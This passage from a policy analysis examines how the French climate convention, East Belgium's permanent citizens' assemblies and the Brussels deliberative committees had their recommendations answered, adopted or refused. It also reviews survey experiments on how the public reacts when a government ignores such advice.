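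Some of the low marks were tactical. About 20 people gave a zero on many of the votes, even where the experts had found that the government had followed the proposal closely. If 20 of the 96 votes on the first question were zeros of this kind, the other 76 members gave an average of about 4.2, which is still a fail. The marks also reflect disappointment, since these members had heard the president and the prime minister make their promises in 2019 and 2020. A government that had promised only a reply might have received better marks for the same bill.

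### Why the counts disagree

Everyone agrees that the Convention's members made 149 proposals and that Macron immediately refused three of them. Figures for what happened to the rest vary so widely that a reader could conclude the Convention had almost completely failed or almost completely succeeded.

| Count | What it covers | Adopted as proposed | Altered or in part | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
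| Government, February 2021 | Its own tracking | 75 "implemented" | 71 under way | 3 |
| Courant, June 2021 | The bill sent to parliament, and executive measures | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | Policy over the longer term | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The last row comes from *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), which examines what eventually happened to the recommendations. The 29% is the remainder after subtracting the paper's two published figures from 100%. Courant finds that about 70 proposals survived in some form, while Averchenkova and colleagues find about 106.

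Part of the gap arises because Courant counted before parliament had finished with the bill, so his figures could not include the later ban on advertising the most polluting cars. He also cites the tax on heavy cars as a bold proposal left out of the bill. The members had wanted to tax cars above 1,400 kilograms. A tax on new cars above 1,800 kilograms came in through the budget in 2022, and the government lowered the threshold to 1,600 in 2024 and 1,500 in 2026. A count that stops in 2021 and looks mainly at one bill will tend to miss this tax, which a later count will include as a proposal adopted in altered form.

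France might have taxed heavy cars without the 150, though, given its need for revenue and the pressure of European emissions rules. Averchenkova and colleagues offer some evidence that the Convention had an effect of its own, since several of its recommendations had not been part of the established political debate before it met. Pfeffer's figure of 33% covers only decisions that the government would not otherwise have taken, so it measures something different from Courant's 10% and from the 71% that Averchenkova and colleagues find adopted in some form.

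Researchers also differed on when an altered proposal counted as rejected. Courant lists the proposed advertising ban among the proposals excluded from the bill, while Martin and Geoffron say the same bill implemented it very partially. Both descriptions are defensible, because the bill banned some advertising but hardly any that companies were buying.

Martin and Geoffron mark the proposal for a carbon label on all products and services as implemented. The bill did create an environmental label that emphasizes carbon. But the government dropped the rule that the label must cover half the packaging, and made compulsory labelling conditional on European law. It also replaced the members' date of 2024 with one five years after the end of some trials. A stricter coder would mark the proposal as altered, and a very strict one might wait to see whether the label appeared before deciding.

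It is also unclear what counts as one proposal. The members' proposal C2.2, on limiting the advertising that people see without choosing to, had seven parts, and Martin and Geoffron gave those parts five different labels.

| What the members wanted to restrict | What the government did | Experts' label |
|---|---|---|
| Billboards | Illuminated ones off from 1 to 6 a.m., none above 10.5 square metres, more power for mayors | Partly implemented |
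| Online advertising | Support for transparency rules in EU law | Taken to European level |
| Leaflets in letterboxes | Three-year trial, in volunteer areas, of delivering only to homes that ask for them | Implemented |
| Advertising of sales and discounts | EU rules against fake discounts | Replaced |
| Free samples | Allowed only on request | Implemented |
| High-carbon prizes in games and raffles | Left to voluntary commitments by the media | Not implemented |
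| Advertising by aeroplane | Fines for breaking existing rules | Partly implemented |

Counting whole proposals gives one altered proposal here, while counting parts gives two successes, one clear failure and four mixed results. It is generous to call the letterbox trial a success, because the members had asked for a ban and the government offered an experiment.

The government was assessing its own record. Courant had observed the members closely and criticized what he saw as a broken promise. The 2025 study was commissioned by the European Climate Foundation, whose chief executive, Laurence Tubiana, had co-chaired the Convention's governance committee. These connections do not make any of the counts wrong, but they are a reason not to treat any one percentage as the neutral figure. On the available evidence, it seems safe to say that the government adopted a small minority of the proposals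 as written, and that weaker versions of many others were in force within a few years.

### Which proposals did better

Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government was more willing to take up incentives than regulation. This fits the pattern in Spanish towns and British select committees, where cheap and agreeable proposals did best. A subsidy for insulating homes pleases owners and builders and costs each taxpayer a little, while a ban on advertising cars hurts a few large companies a lot, and those companies can afford to lobby the ministry. In April 2019 Macron had described the Convention's job mainly in terms of state aid, so the government may have been acting on the part of the mandate it had always wanted.

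They also found that the government responded better to detailed proposals, which is more useful to anyone designing an assembly. In the consumption chapter, the government rejected the members' idea of messages urging people to consume less, saying the Convention had not specified clearly enough which products it meant. Vagueness gave the government an easy reason to refuse, and it also makes a weak response hard to challenge. When the members asked for more compostable packaging without setting amounts or dates, Martin and Geoffron could not really say how far the government's response fell short, whereas they could say exactly how far 20% is from 50%.

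Detail may not be the cause, though. According to Giraudet and colleagues, some measures, particularly on buildings, closely reflected the experts' views. The proposals that experts liked were probably also the ones they helped members work out most fully, and ministries were likely to favor those proposals anyway. Too much detail also caused problems. Martin and Geoffron thought the proposal on environmental education was too detailed for the bill to include in full, although they counted it as implemented because its main idea went into the education code.

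### What Macron promised later conventions

Philippe had told the members in 2019 that if their Convention worked, others would follow. In March 2022, while campaigning for re-election, Macron promised a citizens' convention on the end of life, according to CNE.news' *French President Macron wants a citizens' convention on end-of-life issues* (2022). He said he would put the matter to the nation's representatives or to the people on the basis of its conclusions, but did not say that the conclusions would reach them unaltered.

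That convention met for 27 days over nine sessions, and most of its members came to favour some form of assisted dying. According to the transcript published by the CESE, Macron told them when he received them in April 2023 that they had finished a first stage and were opening a second. In the CESE's summary of his answer, the government and parliament would together write a bill by the end of that summer, using the members' work as a "solid reference".

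This promise set a date but had almost no content. The president had undertaken only to refer to the recommendations, so nobody could accuse him of filtering them, but he was clearly late. The government presented its bill in April 2024, and the bill lapsed two months later when Macron dissolved the National Assembly. Deputies passed a new one in May 2025. In January 2026, nearly three years after the convention reported, the Senate rejected it at first reading, which sent it back to the Assembly.

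A third convention, on French children's school days, weeks and holidays, met from June to November 2025. Its members favoured spreading lessons over five days (most primary schools now use four) and starting later in the morning for older pupils. Ministers can change the school week by decree, so a promise of "direct regulatory application" would have fully bound the government on that change. But local councils would have to pay for more days of canteens and after-school care. Macron's term also ends in spring 2027, so the decision may fall to a successor who did not ask for the advice.

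## What happens when the law obliges a parliament to answer each recommendation?

President Macron broke no law when he went back on his promise to the French Convention. By contrast, the parliament of the German-speaking Community of Belgium, also called East Belgium, is legally obliged to answer each recommendation of its citizens' assemblies. It took on this duty in a decree of 25 February 2019, which also set up the assemblies as a permanent series. The Community has about 77,000 inhabitants in nine municipalities and makes its own laws on education, culture, care and social services. Most of the 25 members of its parliament have another job. By the spring of 2026, the parliament had answered seven assemblies.

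### What the decree requires

*Designing a Permanent Deliberative Citizens' Assembly* (Niessen and Reuchamps, 2019), by two political scientists who helped to design the system, reproduces the decree in English. The decree created a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people and citizens' assemblies of 25 to 50 people. The Council chooses each assembly's single topic, writes its question, picks its experts and sets its budget. Organisers draw assembly members by lot from residents aged 16 or over, including foreigners, and draw Council members from people who have already served in an assembly. Council members serve for 18 months, and a third of the seats change hands every six months. Assemblies decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a four-fifths majority, and outvoted members can attach their own statement.

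Once an assembly has finished, the decree prescribes three public meetings:

1. Members of the assembly present their recommendations to the responsible parliamentary committee and ministers, and discuss them.
2. The committee presents an opinion, written with the ministers, on whether and how each recommendation should go ahead. The members can then respond.
3. Within a year of the second meeting, the committee reports on progress. If necessary, the participants can agree on further meetings.

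Between the second and third meetings, the Council monitors what happens to the recommendations, with help from a permanent secretary whom the parliament employs. The drafters did not make the recommendations binding because they thought the Belgian constitution ruled this out (Clarenne 2023, *Der deutschsprachige Bürgerdialog aus rechtlicher Sicht*).

Article 9, paragraph 2, requires reasons only when the committee rejects a recommendation. A committee that supports one does not have to say whether the assembly persuaded it or whether the government had planned the measure anyway, which makes the assembly's influence harder to trace. The article also does not require reasons when a committee alters a proposal, although committees have usually given some.

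Refusing a recommendation is in one respect easier than accepting it, because the Council monitors only the recommendations that the committee has accepted. The committee has to give its reasons for a refusal once, but it faces questions about an accepted recommendation for a year.

The decree also leaves room for delay, because it sets a deadline for the third meeting, counted from the second, but none for the committee's opinion. The second meeting has usually followed the first by four to six weeks.

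In Ireland and France the government chose the assembly's subject, so it could pick one it wanted to act on. In East Belgium, the 2019 decree let the Citizens' Council choose, so the parliament had to answer recommendations on subjects it had not picked. This makes East Belgium a better test of the duty to respond, though a parliament that volunteers for such a system is probably more open to advice than most.

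### How the parliament answered 45 recommendations

The first assembly made 14 recommendations on care for people who need nursing or live in care homes. The second made 31 on inclusive education, which means teaching children with special needs alongside others. Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps (2024), in *Le Parlement de la Communauté germanophone comme laboratoire de participation citoyenne*, classified the parliament's answers to all 45, using the final reports the parliament published in 2022. Two people coded each recommendation independently, and the team discussed any disagreements. The researchers had attended all the assemblies' meetings and the follow-up meetings in parliament, in person or online.

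They sorted the answers into four groups:

- Full support (8 recommendations), where politicians accepted the proposal without objection or change.
- Partial support (18), where they adjusted it. In 7 cases they kept the aim and changed something else, such as the body responsible. In the other 11 they changed the aim considerably or used the proposal only as inspiration for a different measure.
- "Exists already" (9). In 6 cases politicians admitted that the existing service was hard to find or use and promised to improve that. In 3 they saw no need to do anything.
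- Refusal (10), where the parliament or the government rejected the proposal entirely.

The success rate depends on which of these groups one counts.

| What counts as success | Care, out of 14 | Inclusion, out of 31 | Both, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2 (14%) | 6 (19%) | 8 (18%) |
| Full support, or support with minor changes | 5 (36%) | 10 (32%) | 15 (33%) |
| Any support, full or partial | 9 (64%) | 17 (55%) | 26 (58%) |
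| Any answer except a refusal | 13 (93%) | 22 (71%) | 35 (78%) |

A government could truthfully say that it had refused only 22% of the recommendations, even though it had accepted only 18% as written. The care assembly did much better than the other if anything short of refusal counts as success, but slightly worse if only full support counts.

Gebauer and colleagues coded support for recommendations rather than implementation, because in 2022 it was too early to know what the authorities would carry out. They argue that politicians who support a recommendation take on a moral responsibility to implement it. That is reasonable, but the Spanish municipalities and British governments discussed earlier did nothing about many of the proposals they had accepted.

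The coding also changed between papers. In an earlier workshop paper, *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*, Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues counted 13 care recommendations and no refusals, although they described one proposal that politicians had turned down as outside their powers. The 2024 article has 14 recommendations and one refusal. It also states that politicians changed the basic aim of a majority of the recommendations, but its own figures put only 11 of the 45 in that group. The categories seem sound, but differences of one or two recommendations mean little.

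The figures also do not show what the parliament would have done without the assemblies. Several of the fully supported proposals matched reforms already under way. For example, the inclusion assembly wanted training for teachers and head teachers to cover special education, and the authorities replied that this fitted current reforms and suggestions from the OECD. Gebauer and colleagues found it difficult to tell whether politicians were cherry-picking.

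Assemblies may have more real influence through the partly supported proposals. The care assembly asked for care homes to adopt Tubbe, a Swedish model in which residents help to run the home. The authorities liked the idea but decided to apply it systematically only to future projects, because they did not want to reorganise existing homes. This is weaker than what the assembly wanted, and people already living in care homes gain little from it, but it does more than restate existing policy.

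### The reasons for refusing

The parliament gave five main reasons for its ten refusals: the Community lacked the power to act, other recommendations already covered the point, there was not enough money or staff, the task did not belong to a public authority, or the proposal raised ethical objections. It refused only one recommendation from the care assembly, and the reason was lack of power.

Some of these reasons are easier to check than others. A lawyer can check whether the Community has the power to do something, but it is harder to dispute a committee's view that a themed day on inclusion is not its concern. Many of the refused inclusion proposals were similarly modest, such as themed days in schools and regional workshops. The authorities thought these were merely symbolic or already covered by broader recommendations.

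Modest proposals are usually accepted most often, as in Spain and at Westminster, so it is odd that so many of the refusals here concerned cheap ones. The parliament may have taken the duty seriously enough to refuse harmless proposals openly rather than accept them to improve its acceptance rate. Or the proposals may have been weak.

#### Access to patients' files

The authorities refused only one of the care proposals. The assembly wanted patients to be able to see their own files without a doctor's authorisation, and the files to connect to a new app for the care sector. The authorities replied that this was outside the Community's powers.

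That reason is clear, and the duty to give reasons worked as intended. But somebody could have told the members this before they wrote the recommendation. The request also had no required next step, because the decree's follow-up rules do not oblige the parliament to pass a proposal on to the authority that does have the power.

#### Training for nurses and care assistants

The care assembly's first recommendation dealt with falling interest in care jobs. Members thought the Community's training compared badly with that in neighbouring Germany, where young people can train for care work as paid apprentices without going to university. They proposed a vocational course combining school and work from the tenth year of schooling, and several forms of training that students could easily move between.

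The government and parliament agreed that there was a problem, but replied that the Community could not act without consulting the Flemish and French-speaking Communities, and that the proposal might lower the quality of training. They suggested instead making it easier for people who already had a lower qualification in care to get further training. Gebauer and colleagues class this as partial support with major changes, so the proposal is among the 58% that had some support.

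The members who had pressed for the training proposal did not feel supported. Some of them had joined the Citizens' Council to follow the recommendations, and they met an elected official to discuss the proposal. According to the workshop paper, they found the official "ill-prepared and unwilling to openly engage", decided they were wasting their time and resigned from the Council. At the parliament's final meeting on care, somebody accused them of giving up. A citizen who favoured the scheme blamed the politicians' "sheer unwillingness", since other European countries had managed it.

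Politicians then began inviting Council members to committee meetings more often. Those involved told the researchers they felt valued and listened to. The follow-up on inclusion caused no serious dispute, even though the parliament had refused nine of the inclusion assembly's 31 recommendations, compared with only one of the care assembly's 14.

So members' satisfaction did not follow the rate of refusal. Perhaps people accept a refusal more readily when they have discussed it with the person refusing. This is good for relations between citizens and politicians, but it also means that members' satisfaction is poor evidence of their influence. Better conversation, like a courteous letter, could make it easier for the authority to refuse.

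### Why so many proposals were redundant

Nine of the 45 recommendations asked for something the authorities said already existed. For example, the inclusion assembly recommended supporting self-help groups and introducing inclusion in nursery schools, but the authorities considered the existing provision sufficient in both cases. Gebauer and colleagues attribute this mainly to how late politicians and officials became involved.

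When the Citizens' Council chose the topics, it dropped ten of the public's 23 suggestions because they were outside the Community's powers or too specific to one place or person. Of the remaining 13, only care and inclusion collected the 100 signatures that the rules then required. But when the assemblies began, nobody briefed their members on what the Community could do or was already doing. The health minister took questions at the care assembly's first meeting, but the education minister, whose responsibilities included training, did not attend. After that, elected politicians and officials contributed nothing until the recommendations reached parliament.

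The members relied on experts, mostly local ones whom the permanent secretary had suggested. These included nurses, care home managers and nursing school teachers, who could describe problems in their work but were less likely to know which programmes a ministry was preparing. Members did little research of their own, and during the pandemic they could hardly visit any care homes.

The pandemic did more damage to the inclusion assembly. It interrupted meetings several times, and some small groups lost members. The remaining members did not want to discard the unfinished ideas of those who had left, so the final list included many ideas that the whole assembly had hardly discussed. This probably explains much of the difference in refusals between the two assemblies.

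The same problem arose in a 2017 trial, before the decree. The parliament had asked a group of residents drawn by lot to discuss childcare, and after their first weekend the government published a childcare plan it had prepared earlier. Some participants resented this, as Niessen and Reuchamps report, and the two sides had to settle the matter in their joint meeting.

The simplest remedy is to brief members at the start on powers, budgets and current projects. The Citizens' Council has decided to give new members an information brochure and to enlarge the assemblies. Gebauer and colleagues also suggest involving politicians earlier, while the members are still defining the problem. This would probably lead to fewer redundant proposals, but it could make the assemblies less independent. A brochure is less likely to do so, particularly if the Council commissions it.

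Redundant proposals can still be useful. If a few dozen residents spend several days on a subject and still don't know that a service exists, the service is probably poorly publicized. The authorities accepted this in six of the nine cases. The government also responded to requests from the inclusion assembly by improving its published information about advice for parents and who does what in special education.

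Another change makes recommendations harder to refuse on a technicality. Parliament had rejected some because they were too vague to become law. Organisers now encourage members to explain the purpose of each recommendation more fully, according to Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025), in *The Ostbelgien Model*. If the wording does not work, lawmakers can then look for another way to achieve that purpose. The risk is that politicians and citizens can understand the purpose very differently, as the nurse training case shows.

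### What the parliament has done since

By its fifth anniversary the system, known as the Citizens' Dialogue, had completed four cycles, on care, inclusion, affordable housing and digital skills. According to *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, an article on the German portal Bürgerrat, a report on the 2019–2024 parliamentary term counted 41 recommendations that the parliament had adopted, in full or with changes, and then implemented or reflected in its decisions.

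The figure has to be compared with the total number of recommendations. The housing assembly made 45 proposals, according to *45 ideas on the future of housing* (2022), which brought the total for the first three assemblies to 90. The rate would be 46% if the digital assembly had made no recommendations, but it did make some, so the true rate must be lower.

The report lists 7 effective recommendations from the care assembly and 20 from the housing assembly, which leaves 14 for inclusion and digital skills together. Gebauer and colleagues found that politicians had wholly or partly supported 9 care proposals and 17 on inclusion, more than the 7 and at most 14 that Parliament later counted as effective. The two counts may not use quite the same definitions, but some supported proposals seem to have had no effect by 2024.

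Some of the 41 recommendations led to visible changes. Care homes must have councils of residents' relatives, and all care facilities have an ombudsperson. The care assembly wanted to abolish fees and pay trainees, and the government introduced grants for students in occupations that are short of staff. Students must repay the money if they later work in the occupation outside East Belgium. In 2022 the parliament created an advisory board for people with disabilities, after the inclusion assembly recommended an advisory council.

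Other examples are weaker evidence of influence. The Bürgerrat article lists an average pay rise of about 12% in the care sector as a result of the assembly's call for attractive working conditions, but Gebauer and colleagues say the proposals on care workers' conditions matched reforms already in progress. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* cites a ban on smartphones in schools, which took effect in 2025. One assembly had proposed a partial ban in 2022, and a later group proposed a total one. Many other governments were restricting phones in schools at about the same time, so East Belgium might well have done so anyway.

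A long delay makes it even harder to say what an assembly caused. The inclusion assembly wanted to change the main task of the region's centre for special education. Parliament later passed a decree merging the centre with a special primary school into a new centre for inclusive education, due to start work in 2026. Pesch, a journalist at the regional broadcaster BRF, reports that an agreement between the two bodies running the schools preceded the decree. The assembly may have encouraged that agreement or had nothing to do with it.

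#### The fifth, sixth and seventh assemblies

The fifth assembly dealt with the integration of immigrants. Members of parliament from several parties commented on its recommendations in a debate reported by BRF. José Grommes, of the regional party ProDG, said that much was already happening, that not all the recommendations could be carried out exactly as written, and that politicians should say openly where they had to compromise. Mechtilde Neuens, a Socialist who had taken part in the Dialogue herself, agreed that some recommendations were unworkable and added that others took longer than the follow-up year. She wanted the government to keep reporting after that year.

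Neuens's point reveals a gap in the decree, which allows further meetings after the third but does not require them. A government could therefore call a slow project "in progress" at the final meeting and never have to mention it to the members again. The parliament's rules separately oblige the government to report on the implementation of citizens' recommendations, which partly closes the gap.

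The sixth assembly considered how schools could teach emotional skills and submitted its recommendations on 19 November 2024. The third public meeting took place on 5 February 2026, and the parliament adopted the final report on 30 March, according to the committee chronicle in the Parliament of the German-speaking Community's *Ausschuss II*. That was a little over 16 months after the assembly submitted its recommendations. By comparison, the Irish government took about 20 months to give its first reply to the assembly on biodiversity.

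The seventh assembly, in November 2025, asked how politicians could make old age attractive and rewarding. According to the minutes of *Ausschuss IV* of the Parliament of the German-speaking Community, the committees presented their opinions to the assembly's members on 4 March 2026, with one minister present. Under the original decree, the third meeting is due by March 2027.

These dates are probably the best evidence of what the statute achieves. The parliament has followed the procedure through a pandemic, an election and a change of government. It has also done so on subjects that attract little interest, whereas the Irish report on ageing, which had no strong supporter in government, had received no reply after seven months. A statutory duty therefore seems to ensure that every assembly gets an answer, though it cannot make parliament accept the recommendations.

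#### Who does the monitoring

The duty involves more than an exchange of documents because the Citizens' Council monitors the government during the year. The decree did not say how, and at first the Council's members were unsure what they could expect from politicians. The permanent secretary suggested practical tools, such as a table tracking each recommendation. The pandemic had delayed the care assembly's follow-up, so the Council had to monitor two at once, and its members felt overwhelmed. The Council decided to hold only one assembly a year.

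The Council now does more than the decree requires. Velghe and colleagues report that it regularly arranges informal meetings with ministers and the committee's president, and that its representatives attend committee meetings. If politicians misunderstand a proposal, the representatives can object before the mistake is written into law. As former assembly members, they have the standing to object, which an official from the secretariat would lack.

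Anna Stuers, the permanent secretary, says in the Bürgerrat article that the parliament explained its refusals in a "transparent, detailed and comprehensible" way. She knows the reports better than almost anyone, but she also works for the parliament. The researchers who have studied the Dialogue most closely also have a connection to it, since Reuchamps was on the expert group that designed it, but the figures they published are fairly unflattering.

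Parliament amended the decree five years after passing it, with the support of all its political groups. It dropped the 100-signature threshold, which suggestions from the public had rarely reached, and reduced the number of assemblies to five per parliamentary term. The presidium, in which all the groups sit, can now propose topics. According to Velghe and colleagues, at least one topic must come from the presidium.

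This change may well raise the acceptance rate. If the parliament asks for advice on a law it is about to write, the assembly's proposals will arrive when politicians can use them, and fewer will be redundant. But a higher rate in the next few years would be weaker evidence that the duty to respond had become more effective, because it could result from the parliament choosing topics on which it already wanted advice.

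### Brussels, where politicians sit with the citizens

The Brussels regional parliament and the city's French-speaking parliament dealt differently with late contact between politicians and residents. In December 2019 they changed their internal rules to allow deliberative committees, in which members of parliament and residents chosen by lot work out recommendations together. A committee has 15 politicians and 45 residents in the regional parliament, and 12 politicians and 36 residents in the French-speaking parliament. The politicians are the members of the standing committee that normally handles the subject.

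Reuchamps's *Institutionalizing citizens' assemblies in Belgium* lists six such committees between 2021 and 2023. They covered 5G mobile networks, homelessness, the role of citizens in a crisis, urban biodiversity, training that combines work and study, and noise.

#### Two votes and a follow-up report

Plovie (2023), in *Proposition de modification du Règlement*, sets out revised rules for the French-speaking parliament, based on the experience of the first five committees. When a committee finishes its work, the residents vote on each recommendation in an advisory secret ballot. The politicians then vote in public, and their majority decides. If most residents vote one way and most politicians vote the other way or abstain, the rules invite those politicians to explain why.

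If 30 of the 36 residents support free training vouchers but 7 of the 12 politicians vote against them, the proposal fails. Each of the seven must then immediately explain their vote in person to the residents, which leaves them more exposed than signing a committee's written opinion weeks later would. The rule has a small gap when the politicians split six to six. The proposal still fails because it lacks a majority, but nobody has to explain, because the opponents are not a majority either.

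Recommendations that pass go back to the standing committee, which has six months to publish a follow-up report, or nine if the parliament's bureau has referred any of them to another committee. The report must give detailed reasons whether or not the committee acts on a recommendation, so the duty is broader than the one in East Belgium. The committee presents the report in public and invites the residents to give their opinion of it. If a recommendation is a matter for another assembly or institution, the president of the parliament sends it there. Under a rule like this, the East Belgian request about patients' files would have been sent to the institution responsible for it.

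However, a follow-up report after six months can cover the politicians' plans but hardly their results, and the rules do not require a second report. East Belgium's third meeting comes later, so it can review results.

The Brussels procedure also makes uptake hard to compare. In East Belgium the parliament receives everything the assembly approved, so the figures include its refusals. In Brussels the politicians vote down measures they dislike before the recommendations leave the committee. If residents propose 40 measures and the politicians vote down 15, the follow-up report covers only the other 25. Acting on 20 of those would look like a success rate of 80%, but it would be 50% of the original proposals. Most of the politicians who write the follow-up report have already voted for the recommendations in it, so they are mostly reporting on themselves and the ministers.

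#### What the politicians say

For *Fusing representative and deliberative democracy*, Simon and Vrydagh (2023) interviewed 14 people involved in the first five committees, eight of them members of parliament. None called the experiment a failure. One politician liked working with the residents because "majority and opposition, we are all on the same level". Another hoped the residents would learn how difficult it is to pass a law.

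The politicians were often unsure whether to guide the discussion with what they knew or to sit back and listen. Most tried to do both. But they knew the subjects better than the residents and were used to debating, and some dominated the conversation. Simon and Vrydagh question how far the recommendations were the residents' own ideas. When the time came to vote, the politicians returned to party lines and argued at length over the wording while the residents sat through it.

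In the committee on biodiversity, some residents wanted to recommend protecting the Friche Josaphat, an area of open land whose future was politically sensitive. Socialist Party politicians pressed the head of the team running the discussions to tell participants that no recommendation could mention it. The team refused. If it had agreed, the proposal would have been dropped without a vote, and neither the rule on explaining votes nor the follow-up report would have applied to it.

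The other committees also had problems. Citizens had petitioned for the committees on homelessness and biodiversity, but the parliament reworded their questions without consulting them, and the petitioners disowned the result. The committee on the role of citizens in a crisis sat under the French-speaking parliament, which had little power over the subject. Critics of the 5G committee accused Ecolo, the green party that had championed the whole system, of using the residents to avoid responsibility for an unpopular technology.

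In March 2023, Simon and Vrydagh thought it was too early to judge what the committees had changed. Closer contact with politicians had not removed the need for better information. Plovie's revision calls for more explanation of the parliament's powers, its budget and the political context, and for officials to be available throughout. The East Belgian researchers proposed much the same remedy.

The Brussels parliaments may also set up a deliberative committee only when they think one useful, so a parliament that does not want to write more follow-up reports can stop convening committees. The East Belgian parliament must hold its assemblies unless it changes the decree. Velghe and colleagues think this requirement has secured the East Belgian system beyond elections, and they are less confident about Brussels.

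## Is a reasoned refusal enough, or should recommendations be binding?

The parliament of East Belgium may refuse any recommendation if it gives its reasons. Some people think an authority that has asked residents to give up their weekends should have to carry out what they recommend. The disagreement is partly about what the public will accept, which researchers have tested in survey experiments, and partly about who has the right to make rules for everyone else.

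### How the public reacts to a refusal

Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, tested whether ignoring a mini-public does more damage than never holding one. In June and July 2020, 3,102 adults in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, read one of five randomly assigned versions of an invented newspaper article about how the Flemish government had decided to spend an extra €10 million on transport. In three versions, 50 residents chosen by lot had listened to experts, deliberated and recommended two measures, and the government had adopted both, one or neither. In the other two, the government had held no mini-public and had either discussed the matter internally or consulted experts and interest groups.

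Respondents then gave ratings on seven-point scales. Compared with a decision that the government had only discussed internally, adopting both recommendations raised the perceived fairness of the process by 0.64 points and willingness to accept the decision by 0.45. Adopting neither lowered fairness by 0.64, acceptance by 0.53 and trust in the government by 0.24. On these figures, a government that always adopted either all or none of its mini-public's recommendations would have to adopt them slightly more than half the time to get the same average acceptance as it would by deciding internally.

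When the government adopted only one of the two measures, the ratings were 0.15 to 0.32 points lower than when there had been no mini-public. Van Dijk and Lefevere had made no prediction about this case and treat the result as exploratory, but most real authorities adopt recommendations only in part.

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, found no such backlash in Ireland. They asked 1,309 adults whether they wanted a basic income of €200 a week for everyone, then told each to imagine that the decision had gone against their preference. In a third of the scenarios there was no mini-public. In another third, a mini-public had agreed with the respondent, but parliament or the voters in a referendum had overruled it. In the rest, the mini-public had disagreed with the respondent and the final decision had followed its advice. The two teams used scales of different lengths, so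 the table gives each effect as a percentage of the full scale.

| Compared with having no mini-public | Flanders | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, if the decision followed the advice | +10.7% | +9.6% |
| Acceptance, if the decision followed the advice | +7.5% | +5.8% |
| Fairness, if the decision ignored the advice | −10.7% | +4.5% |
| Acceptance, if the decision ignored the advice | −8.8% | +1.4% (could be chance) |

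The two experiments found very similar effects when the government followed a mini-public's advice, but different effects when it ignored the advice. One reason may be that the Irish respondents were all on the losing side, so an ignored mini-public had always agreed with them. They may have taken some comfort in learning that a well-informed group of citizens shared their view. Germann and colleagues also told everyone, including those whose story had no mini-public, that the government could have consulted one. Those respondents may have felt that it had passed up the chance, which would make even an ignored mini-public look good by comparison. In most places nobody would miss an assembly that the government never called, so the Flemish comparison is probably more realistic.

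In Ireland, letting voters make the final decision in a referendum had a larger effect than any mini-public. It raised perceived fairness by about 1.5 points out of 10 and acceptance by about 1.2, even though every respondent was on the losing side. The mini-public's benefits appeared only among people with little trust in politicians.

### Whether reasons soften a refusal

Neither team told respondents the government's reasons for ignoring the advice, which a duty to respond would require it to give. The nearest evidence comes from an older Swedish experiment that did not involve mini-publics. In *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction* (Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson 2016), 975 people read about politicians who were deciding whether to let more immigrants settle permanently. In some versions the politicians had followed the public debate closely, in others they had also explained their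 views, and in the rest there had been no real debate.

Reading that politicians had listened raised willingness to comply with the decision by 1.2 points out of 10, and reading that they had listened and explained raised it by 1.0. Getting the decision one wanted raised it by 3.1. Explaining therefore added nothing measurable to listening, although respondents did notice it and rated politicians who had also explained themselves about 0.4 points more responsive. This is a weak test of reasons because respondents read only that the politicians had explained their thinking, not what the explanation was. The study also had no version in which politicians explained without listening, as a ministry does when it sends out a stock refusal.

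Esaiasson and colleagues also followed 214 parents who protested against a plan to reorganise the schools in a Swedish suburb. The council compromised, and about half of the protesters got what they wanted. All the parents dealt with the same politicians in the same process, but those satisfied with the decision rated the politicians about 1.7 points out of 10 more responsive than those who were not. People seem to judge whether politicians listened to them largely by the result. If so, even an excellent explanation will leave many on the losing side convinced that the politicians did not listen.

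Belgian researchers have designed experiments on refusals. In *Decision Acceptance in Times of Participatory Political Decision-Making*, Goovaerts, De Fine Licht and Marien vary how politicians respond when they do not follow advice on climate and safety policy, and expect public reasons to limit the damage. In *Free fall or soft landing?*, Boelen and Steyvers compare a refusal with a substantive explanation, a refusal without one, and a refusal after which residents can object again. The last resembles the meetings in East Belgium where members answer the parliament's opinion.

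An experiment of this kind measures how people react to a short story about a refusal, but real refusals differ in several ways. Many people never hear about them. Even among the Irish respondents, who had just read the story, 22% could not correctly say whether it had included a mini-public. Those who do hear may have seen the authority refuse several assemblies, and Germann and colleagues suggest that repeated refusals could cause a backlash that a single one does not. Assembly members have also given up weeks of their time, and the low marks that members of the French climate convention gave their government suggest that assembly members take refusal harder than a newspaper reader would.

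The larger limitation is that these studies measure approval, so a false reason that people accept because nobody has checked it will score as well as a true one. An authority could use such findings to make its refusals more acceptable without giving better reasons.

### Whether the public wants binding assemblies

In the Sciences Po survey of four countries, majorities thought governments should have to implement assemblies' recommendations. Bächtiger, in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal*, reports much more caution in experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland. Respondents judged hypothetical designs whose features varied at random, so that researchers could estimate how much each feature affected their judgments. Most people found mini-publics moderately attractive but were very reluctant to give them power. Support was higher among people who had taken part in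 one and among those who trusted other citizens but not politicians.

The two results are compatible, because a survey question about obliging governments to act prompts people to think about governments that ignore citizens, while a choice between designs makes them think about who would get the power. Már and Gastil found in *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* that respondents in three US states were on average unsure about mini-publics or leaned towards distrust. According to Pilet and colleagues (2023), politically disengaged people support citizens' assemblies only if they expect to like the outcome.

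Bächtiger's respondents also wanted powerful mini-publics to be large or to need large majorities, for which there is a good statistical reason. Suppose that 45% of a town's residents would support a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour if they all went through an assembly's meetings. A random group of 50 would still produce a majority in favour about one time in five. With 500 members, this would happen about one time in ninety. If the group of 50 needed 40 votes to approve the limit, the chance would be less than one in a million. Real assemblies consist of volunteers who influence one another, so the true odds are probably worse. A bare majority in a small group is therefore a poor basis for a binding rule.

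### Lafont: obeying people you did not choose

The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes the best-known case against binding assemblies in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). She argues that people in a democracy must be able to see its laws as their own, which requires them to take part in the argument over those laws. An assembly's members do take part, but the process is meant to change their minds, so by the end they no longer think like the public they were picked to resemble. The better the assembly works, the wider this gap becomes. If its recommendations were binding, everyone else would have to obey conclusions they had not reached, drawn by people they had not chosen and could not remove, which Lafont calls blind deference.

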